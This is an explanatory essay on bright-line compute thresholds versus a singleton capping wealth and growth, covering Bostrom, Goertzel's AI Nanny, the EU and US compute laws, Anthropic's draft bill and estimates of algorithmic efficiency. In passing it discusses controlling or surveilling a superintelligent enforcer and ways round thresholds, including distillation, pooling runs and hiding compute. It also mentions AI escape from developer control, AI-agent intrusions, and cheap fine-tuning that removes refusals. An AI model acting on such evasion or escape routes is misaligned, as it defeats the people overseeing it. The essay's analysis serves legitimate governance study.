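# Bright-line capability thresholds as an alternative to capping wealth and growth

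## What is the bright-line proposal, and what is it a reply to?

A bright-line capability threshold is a rule that forbids an activity, or attaches duties to it, once it passes a stated point that anyone with the right measurements can check. In artificial intelligence, the usual example is a set amount of computation used to train one model. Developers may carry on freely until they exceed that amount, at which point they have broken the rule or taken on new obligations. A few laws already contain such thresholds.

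The bright-line proposal uses bright lines on a much larger scale. It concerns a single authority, human or artificial, that has to make sure nobody builds something able to overthrow it or cause a global catastrophe. According to the proposal, the authority can do this by forbidding a few specific things, such as training runs above a set size. It doesn't need to control everyone else's computing power, wealth and growth, even though any of these could go into building a rival.

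### Why a singleton seems to need a cap on growth

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with such an authority, "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would count, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability) that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could count if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. A world government on Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach of the planet.

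The argument for a general cap starts from the first power. If the rest of the world keeps getting richer under a singleton, some firm, state or faction will eventually have more computers and money than the singleton did when it took charge, and may then be able to buy or build whatever made the singleton supreme. An authority that can no longer prevent this is, by definition, not a singleton. So, the argument goes, a singleton must cap each actor's total compute, wealth or growth, whatever the actor intends to do with them.

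The link from wealth to power is plausible. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, discussed it in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. A reader's notes on the book, sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, record the claim that if only some groups give up a transformative technology, the groups that defect will gradually become rich and powerful enough to take over. According to the notes, only a global totalitarian state could make everyone give up technology broadly.

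However, Bostrom's definition does not by itself lead to a general cap, because it requires the ability to stop threats, which an agency can have without restraining anyone until a threat appears. Two passages in his paper bear on how much restraint he had in mind. In one, a superintelligent singleton is almost invisible in daily life, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that might do little more than guarantee security. In the other, an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to stop others catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security".

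The first passage fits the bright-line proposal well. The second fits it only partly, because "especially" does not mean "only", and because catching up depends on relative position. A singleton that insisted on staying ahead in every field would have to hold others back in every field, while one that cared only about the areas essential to its security could let others overtake it in farming, medicine and shipbuilding. How much it would have to restrict others therefore depends largely on how short the list of essential areas is, and Bostrom did not provide that list.

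Bostrom's paper does give a reason to hope that the list is short. When one state stagnates or ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may come in from abroad. Bostrom pointed out that none of these correctives would operate in a bad singleton. If a general cap were set at the wrong level, there would therefore be no flourishing society outside it to expose the mistake.

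### The reply

Wealth and computers can't overthrow an authority until someone turns them into something that can, such as an AI system that can outthink the authority or an engineered pathogen. If there are few such things, and making any of them involves a step conspicuous enough to catch, then an enforcer can guard those steps and ignore the resources. The enforcer is whatever body maintains the line worldwide, such as a treaty coalition, a world authority or a superintelligent AI. If a country grew a hundred times richer, filled its territory with data centres and used them all for drug discovery and film-making, the enforcer would have no reason to intervene.

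In its strongest form the reply also turns the argument around, because general caps have problems of their own. A cap on growth gives nearly everyone a reason to evade it or to join a revolt, while a narrow ban provokes only the few who want the forbidden thing. Worse, the cap may not even work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was no friend of narrow bans, but Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argued that advancing technology lets people cause more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. If he was right, an enforcer that freezes everyone's income today will still find the poorest actors within reach of catastrophe later on, because the price has come down to meet them. It must then lower the cap again and again, or else stop the particular research that lowers the price. An enforcer that can do the latter is already drawing narrow lines. (The cap's defender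 can answer that slower growth would itself slow the research. That is probably true to some extent, though it makes the cap a very expensive way of doing it.)

Goertzel used the same trend to argue against a precursor of the bright line, the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "fine-grained relinquishment", under which humanity would give up selected dangerous technologies and keep the rest. Kurzweil had conceded that the hardest issue was how narrowly to define what to give up, but he thought it could be resolved. Goertzel doubted that, because a selective ban becomes harder to enforce as destruction becomes easier. His objection has held up better than most of the 2011 debate, and much of the case against compute thresholds is a version of it.

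Recent writers have put the reply in more practical terms. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to block autonomous, general-purpose AI that surpasses humans and to encourage what he calls Tool AI instead. In *Keep The Future Human*, he expects Tool AI to remain "an enormous industry" even under compute caps, because people would still train and run smaller models. This is an advocate's forecast, but it shows what kind of economy people making this reply have in mind.

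A preference for narrow rules can also come from distrust of singletons. The Windows on Theory post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) cautions against any measure that cedes control to a supposedly good AI, weakens competition among AI providers or reserves advanced AI for a chosen few. It accepts safety restrictions only if they are "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks". Someone with this view might support the bright line while rejecting the singleton outright.

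### The gatekeeper and the AI Nanny

Two imagined enforcers come close to the reply, and they differ a good deal in how much they would restrict.

Tegmark's gatekeeper is the closer one. *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures, which Conn (2017) summarised for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The gatekeeper is a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Its world has human-machine cyborgs and many helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans. The summary mentions no cap on wealth, but Conn writes that technological progress is "forever stymied", even though the gatekeeper
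 blocks only one invention. The most likely explanation is that much of the technology people might otherwise hope for depends on further superintelligence.

In "Reversion", another scenario on Conn's list, people avoid superintelligence by returning to an Amish-style, pre-technological life, which amounts to the most extreme form of a general cap. In "1984", also on the list, a human-led surveillance state permanently curtails progress toward superintelligence by banning certain kinds of AI research. As written, that ban is not obviously broader than the gatekeeper's. The policing makes the "1984" world oppressive, and a narrow ban does not rule out such policing.

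Goertzel's AI Nanny is a fuller and more intrusive design. He imagined a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to online and physical surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a massive contingent of robots. Its built-in goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would also be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would be required to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

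The Nanny would do the opposite of capping wealth. Goertzel wanted it to help abolish the scarcity of useful goods, from food, water and housing to computers. The enforcer would therefore be handing out computers that someone might use to build a rival to it. It could presumably take that risk because it would be watching what people did with them. Its mandate over technology has no fixed limit, since it stops whatever it judges to be a threat to its goals. The Nanny therefore supports half of the reply, by showing that an enforcer might let everyone grow rich, but it gives up the other half, which is the limit on what the enforcer may look at and forbid.

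Goertzel's own statements also differ on how long the restriction would last. In 2011, one of his premises was that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. His 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for two kinds of Nanny. One would delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds the human level, until people understood how to bring it about well. The other would prevent it permanently.

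Critics asked Goertzel how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He compared the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison holds as long as the Nanny remains far more intelligent than those it supervises, but its own programming would discourage it from raising its intelligence quickly. Its security would therefore depend on nobody else catching up, and the worry that someone might also makes general caps tempting.

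The wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, think a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of making a superintelligence friendly. A treaty coalition avoids this objection, but it also lacks the enormous lead in intelligence that Goertzel's answer relied on. It has to use inspectors and measurements instead, so a bright line matters more for it.

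### Rules and standards

The distinction in legal theory between rules and standards explains much of the line's appeal. A rule fixes in advance what people may do, as a speed limit of 100 km/h does. A standard sets a general requirement and leaves its content to be decided later, as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed does. A compute ceiling is a rule, while the Nanny's mandate against threatening technologies is a standard.

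Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker must work out beforehand where the limit belongs. Standards tend to cost more afterwards, because people have to interpret them when deciding how to act, and an adjudicator has to interpret them again when judging what people did. Kaplow argued that where people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to their plans, their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule than it would a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. This is one consideration among others for ordinary harms, but it is close to decisive for a machine that could overthrow the authority, because there may be no adjudicator left to supply the content.

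A compute ceiling also makes it easy for developers to check their own compliance. A hospital that trains a small model to read scans can easily see that it falls far below the ceiling and doesn't need anyone's permission, whereas under a standard such as "no dangerous AI" it would have to guess whether its model was allowed.

A fixed threshold also restrains the enforcer. An authority that may act only against runs above a published figure has to claim that a particular run exceeded it, and others can test that claim, whereas an authority that may act against "threats to stability" can call anything it likes a threat. The restraint is weaker in a singleton than in an ordinary state, because a singleton by definition has no higher agency to hold it to its own rule. In Bostrom's democratic version, where the inhabitants or their representatives decide the singleton's goals, citizens could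 at least use a bright line to tell when their government had overstepped. In a machine singleton, the restraint would have to be part of the machine's goals from the beginning.

A rule stated in one easily measured quantity will be both overinclusive and underinclusive, as lawyers put it, covering some harmless things and missing some harmful ones. A very large model that only predicts the weather might exceed a compute ceiling, and a small model built to design pathogens might fall below it. An enforcer can reduce these errors by adding detail, such as exemptions for some models and lower ceilings for others. Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as separate from whether its content is set before or after the act, so a complicated rule is still a rule. But each added distinction makes the rule harder to check and gives developers another definition to dispute.

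### The units, and a worked example

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic arithmetic step on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training is the process of creating an AI model, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. Inference is running the model after training, which takes additional compute. A compute threshold is a bright line stated as an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

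How much a developer can achieve under such a line depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given capability needs. If efficiency triples in a year, the same capability needs a third as much compute by the end of the year. The safety margin is the compute a dangerous capability needs today divided by the compute the line permits.

In an invented example, the line is set at 10^25 FLOP and a dangerous capability currently needs 10^27, so the safety margin is a factor of 100. If the compute required falls threefold each year, the margin falls to about 33 after one year, 11 after two and 1.2 after four. A couple of months later it drops below 1, and a developer can build the dangerous capability without breaking any rule. Erosion here means this shrinking of the margin while the line stays fixed.

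If the margin starts at M and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the margin after t years is M/g^t, and the line stops protecting anybody after log M / log g years. This time grows only with the logarithm of the starting margin. A line ten times stricter, at 10^24 FLOP, raises that margin from 100 to 1,000, but if efficiency triples each year, it adds only about two years of protection.

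The same figures illustrate how a bright line differs from a general cap. A firm that carries out a hundred different training runs of 10^25 FLOP each uses 10^27 FLOP in total, as much as the dangerous run would need. The usual kind of compute threshold applies to each run separately, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP would permit all hundred. A general cap of 10^26 FLOP on the firm's total would forbid this, even if all the models were only for forecasting rain.

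### Five conditions

The reply succeeds only if five things are true of the world, and the questions that follow test them.

1. Danger begins at an identifiable point. Something measurable has to separate the dangerous activity from the rest, and an actor who stays on the permitted side has to be tolerable however rich it becomes. This asks more of the world when the enforcer is human. A coalition of governments might lose its supremacy to a wealthy bloc with ordinary armies and no forbidden machine, whereas a superintelligence would presumably have less to fear from money alone.

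2. The enforcer can see a crossing in time. Here the physical bulk of AI training helps. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to a book that calls for a worldwide halt, states could probably detect and monitor every relevant data centre for as long as training a cutting-edge AI takes more than 100,000 chips. Such sites draw their power through transmission lines that almost always run above ground, and burying the lines is expensive and itself hard to conceal. The estimate carries its own condition, namely that the number of chips stays high.

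3. The point of danger stays put, or the line can follow it. Better algorithms can lower the compute that a given model needs, or raise what a given amount of compute can produce, and either way the safety margin shrinks. If Anyone Builds It attributes this progress mainly to research and engineering by people with relatively rare skills. An enforcer could therefore try to slow it at the source, but it would then be regulating what people study as well as what they build.

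4. Permitted activities do not add up to the forbidden one. The hundred legal runs in the example are harmless if they produce a hundred separate small models. They are a way round the line if their owner can combine the results into one system as capable as the forbidden one. The same goes for a hundred owners who pool their permitted shares, and for compute spent on inference, which a limit on training leaves untouched.

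5. The controls needed to keep the line stay narrow. A limit on training runs is of little use if nobody knows where the chips are, and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues accordingly adds controls on chips and on research to its compute limit. Each addition may be sensible on its own, and enough of them would bring back the general supervision that the bright line was meant to avoid. One comment in the forum discussion of *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* describes how this could happen. A promise to watch only specialised chips would fail if developers learned to do without them, even at some loss of efficiency, and the surveillance proposals would then simply become more invasive. The commenter also doubted that a government would ever install only the minimum equipment for measuring the size of a training run, and wanted people to count the cost of the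 system they would actually get. That is a prediction about governments, with no data behind it, but a defender of the bright line has to show why it would turn out wrong.

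## What do today's compute thresholds require, and why were they drawn on compute?

Governments began to adopt compute thresholds in 2023, and these laws offer some evidence about how the bright-line proposal could be enforced. The evidence is only partial because the laws attach duties such as testing and reporting to large training runs, but don't forbid any run because of its size.

Developers estimate the training compute of the usual kind of language model as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in its training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes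 about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The cost is lower than the exponents might suggest. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, or $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost ten times as much, and one of 10^23 only about $140,000. (These are rough figures for the final run alone, without staff, data or failed experiments.)

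### The European lines

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's recitals, this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting a model's training into stages.

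A developer that crosses the line must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has a separate power to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but a high FLOP count does not by itself lead to a withdrawal.

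The European threshold can be overridden in both directions. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer above 10^25 may contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In the legal terms introduced earlier, the Act uses a rule to decide who has to come forward and a standard, which officials apply using their judgement, to decide who stays in the class.

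A second European figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine which models count as general-purpose. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model must exceed that amount and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The duties at this level are lighter and consist mostly of documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A large weather model can exceed 10^23 FLOP and still fall outside the definition, because it can't do much besides predict weather. The guidelines thus address one of the overinclusion problems of a pure compute ceiling, but they rely on a definition that people can dispute.

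Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning falls below these thresholds, and so does a short fine-tuning run that removes a model's trained refusals, since that takes very little compute.

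### The American lines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the work, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, and set no penalty of its own. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

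Besides covering training runs, the order required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast internal connections, to report its location and total computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The duty applied even if nobody had yet used the cluster for a large run. It didn't cap anything, but the first American compute threshold came with a wider duty to report hardware, which is some evidence for the worry that narrow lines need broad supporting controls.

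California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, kept the 10^26 threshold and counts compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Any developer of a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger firms.

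The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost test of $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models distilled from larger ones, meaning trained on their outputs. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that dropped this ban and brought the Act close to California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

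The Illinois House then passed SB 315 unanimously. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes it as the strictest state bill so far, with the same transparency requirements as California's and New York's laws. It also requires outside audits to check that companies follow their own safety policies, and it applies only to the very largest developers.

### A trigger is not a ban

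These laws use training compute to decide who must test and report, whereas an enforcer guarding against a rival would use it to decide what nobody may build. The enforcer can still learn something about measurement from the laws, because legislators on two continents have defined training compute, specified what counts toward it and based duties on it.

It gives the enforcer much less evidence about compliance. A company that crosses the European or Californian threshold takes on costs it can afford and can still sell its model. Under a ban it would lose the model, so it would have far more reason to hide the training run, misreport its compute or move abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, both endorsed the Illinois bill. Transformer takes this as a sign that they do not expect compliance to be onerous. Their support for such a law is a poor guide to how they would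 behave if their main product were banned.

Lawmakers did not derive these figures from a measured point of danger. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, a group the Commission expects to change with the state of the art. The threshold roughly matched the leading models of the time. By late 2026 the leading models had reached about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If Europe had made its threshold a worldwide ban, all of those models would be illegal, but the figure is not evidence of whether such a ban would have been wise.

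### The case for compute

AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also measurable, developers know the amount early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives similar reasons and adds that compute is essential for training. Training requires a great many arithmetic operations, but not any particular data set or researcher.

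Developers can estimate a model's training compute early because the formula above multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of data, and they choose both before training starts. The AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the recitals expect developers to know before a model is complete that it will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. Because of their physical scale, large runs also often leave electricity and cloud-rental bills that an inspector can compare with the developer's figure.

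Some other measures are available later than compute. Nobody can count a model's users until after its release, and test scores arrive during or after training, when a dangerous model may already exist and could be stolen. The number of parameters is known in advance but doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model, and revenue describes a company instead of a model. Late information may be good enough for a regulator who only wants a safety report before release. An enforcer who must prevent a rival from existing needs to know before the run finishes, so the timing argument for compute is stronger for a ban than for the laws that actually use it.

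Compute thresholds also have a practical appeal for anyone who dislikes general caps. Training near the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, so a high threshold exempts almost everyone.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, criticized this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that compute thresholds, as governments had implemented them, were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes rapidly.

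The uncertainty arises because researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as compute rises, but are much worse at forecasting which abilities will appear at which size, and regulators care about the abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* acknowledges "occasional surprising leaps" in performance. So a line at 10^26 might be well below the compute at which dangerous abilities appear, or slightly above it, and the smooth error curve would look the same in both cases.

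To show the rapid change, Hooker pointed to small models that outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters. Seven months later Meta released a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters that roughly matched it on common tests. The difference in FLOP is smaller, because Meta trained its small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, or around a fifth as much compute for a model with about a twenty-second as many parameters. Compute therefore tracks capability better than parameter counts do. A fivefold drop in seven months is still a large change for a fixed threshold to accommodate, though one pair of models can't establish a general rate, and Falcon may have used compute inefficiently.

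The Harvard JOLT Digest, a law and technology publication, attributes this pattern to distillation and more efficient design. Distillation can produce a powerful model with a fraction of the FLOP. Efficient designs include "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, so a developer can add parameters without a matching increase in compute. European regulators have partly anticipated distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Technology's Legal Edge reports, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it met the test. This rule works well enough when one company makes both models, but it is harder to apply when a company trains on the outputs of a competitor's model and does not know how much compute went into it.

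Heim and Koessler had largely accepted the point about risk. They called training compute an imperfect proxy and proposed using it as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. They argued that evaluations and risk assessments should inform what precautions a developer must take, and that regulators should not decide this on compute alone. A filter can tolerate many errors. If it flags a harmless model, the developer wastes some money on tests, and if it misses a dangerous one, other rules may still apply.

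This answer defends the existing laws, but it doesn't justify a ban on training runs above a set size. Such a ban does what Heim and Koessler advised against, because it imposes the most drastic precaution on the basis of the FLOP count alone. A defender of the ban could reasonably argue that compute doesn't have to measure risk accurately, as long as nothing below the line is dangerous enough to threaten the enforcer and we accept losing many harmless models above it. Hooker's objection that compute and risk are loosely related therefore has limited force against a ban with a wide safety margin. Her objection that the relationship keeps changing is much stronger, because the change erodes that margin.

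### The American dispute over 10^25

In late 2026 these arguments reached Congress as a dispute over where to set the threshold. In October a draft federal safety bill by Anthropic leaked to the press. The bill classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of California's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

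Exceeding 10^25 would not have made a model illegal under the draft. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, to block a model the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Although this test includes numbers, it is a standard rather than a bright line, because the judge would have had to decide whether the risk was imminent.

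Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticised the bill's threshold as far too high. The blogger thezvi made the same criticism in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and pointed out that the intrusion by AI agents at the company Hugging Face earlier in the year would not have met the threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Anthropic had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them.

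On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the frontier (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. The fifth principle includes a power to forbid, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it would apply to models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, not to models above a FLOP threshold.

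The proposed speed limit comes closer to a bright-line prohibition than anything in the draft bill. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, describes it as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build a more capable successor. The rule would forbid that help outright, and it does not mention compute or wealth. The waiting period would be easy to measure, but deciding what counts as help would be harder.

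Sacks objected again the same day. EconoTimes reports that he argued a 10^25 cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models and would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. Better-funded laboratories could absorb those costs more easily, so a safety rule might protect large companies from competition.

Sacks was right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, but models trained with about that much compute may still be dangerous. A threshold meant to pick out the leading developers has to rise as their training runs grow, while one meant to keep a given capability out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve. Sacks was judging the figure by the first purpose, which implies raising it. Someone worried about what a small laboratory can do with 10^25 FLOP, now that each FLOP accomplishes more than it did in 2023, could want to lower it.

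The complaint about costs is reasonable when a bill relies on a compute threshold alone, since a well-funded start-up can afford $14 million of computing. Several American bills therefore add a revenue test. The LessWrong post *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a draft federal bill with two tiers of duties for developers above the compute threshold. Those with at least $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish transparency reports and disclose serious incidents within 15 days. Those with at least $500 million would have heavier duties, including twice-yearly audits. Developers with less than $50 million would have none of these duties, which addresses most of Sacks's concern about small firms.

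A revenue test would, however, leave a serious loophole in a ban. A laboratory with rich investors can pay for an enormous training run while reporting no revenue, and its model would be just as dangerous. An enforcer would have to drop the exemption, which would strengthen Sacks's complaint, because small developers would then face a prohibition instead of the report that American law now requires.

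## How fast do efficiency gains lower the compute a capability needs?

How long a ban on large training runs lasts depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency rises, and estimates range from about 1.5x to 60x a year. A 1,000-fold safety margin lasts 17 years at the lowest rate and 20 months at the highest.

### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from the design of the network. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. Researchers have since improved many details, such as how the network encodes word order, as well as the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, undid several of these changes in a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Undoing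 most of the changes individually raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Undoing all of them together, including the move from LSTMs, raised it by a factor of 7.9. The separate factors multiply to 21.7, so the improvements evidently overlap.

Better training data may matter more. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he thought new architectures and a new optimiser called Muon were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years. They trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the data improvement came from filtering,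 for example with a classifier that predicts which web pages will help a model learn.

Developers also improve a model after its main training run, which is called post-training. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho for the research organisation Epoch AI, lists estimated gains of 5x to 30x for most individual post-training innovations. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests. The extra compute these models use at inference offsets part of that gain.

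The largest single savings can come from distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its larger teacher model with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Ho points out that if nobody has ever trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a 10^25 run reach higher ones, which matters a great deal for a ban.

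An enforcer starting in late 2026, however, would face leading models that had already reached about 10^27 FLOP. If it banned training above 10^25 without withdrawing those models, developers could still use them as teacher models for new systems, even though they are a hundred times above the limit. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are already public. If the enforcer let people use its own powerful AI, developers could use that as a teacher too.

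### The main estimates

The best-known figure, 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and a different group of co-authors. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from an existing formula for a model's error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

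N and D again stand for parameters and training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D are, and the other two terms are the error added when a model is too small or is trained on too little text. Ho and his co-authors let the contribution of each parameter and each piece of data grow exponentially over time, and chose the growth rates that best fit the published results. These rates implied that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months.

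The 95% confidence interval for efficiency growth, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5x to 64x a year. Ho also records an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that he calls potentially devastating. The model assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any date, and correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

In December 2025 Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6x. They combined results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

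C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises when a developer gives the same recipe more compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability C therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

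Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a small error in k changes the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x. The intervals across the three families range from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. Each family contains only four models. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest headline figure is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once a developer has reached it. Using scores from an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, he fitted a line for each score level through the models that had set a new low for training compute between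 2023 and 2025. The median slope was 16x a year, and a mean using his subjective weights was about 60x. His overall judgement was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

The slopes behind these averages range from about 2x at one score level to about 30,000x at another. The 30,000x slope starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute, but *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* acknowledges that the field did not make an order of magnitude of progress in that week. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the weighted mean fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the median is the better figure to use.

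### Why they disagree, and which one applies to a ban

The estimates measure different things. The 3x figure leaves out post-training, which improved quickly after 2023. The 6x figure leaves out distilled models, which Scher reasonably included because future developers will learn from existing models by default. The later studies also rely on benchmarks that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on, so some of the measured progress may not carry over to other work. A harder target also makes algorithms look responsible for almost all the gain, as Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition, because an early model might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match a recent one.

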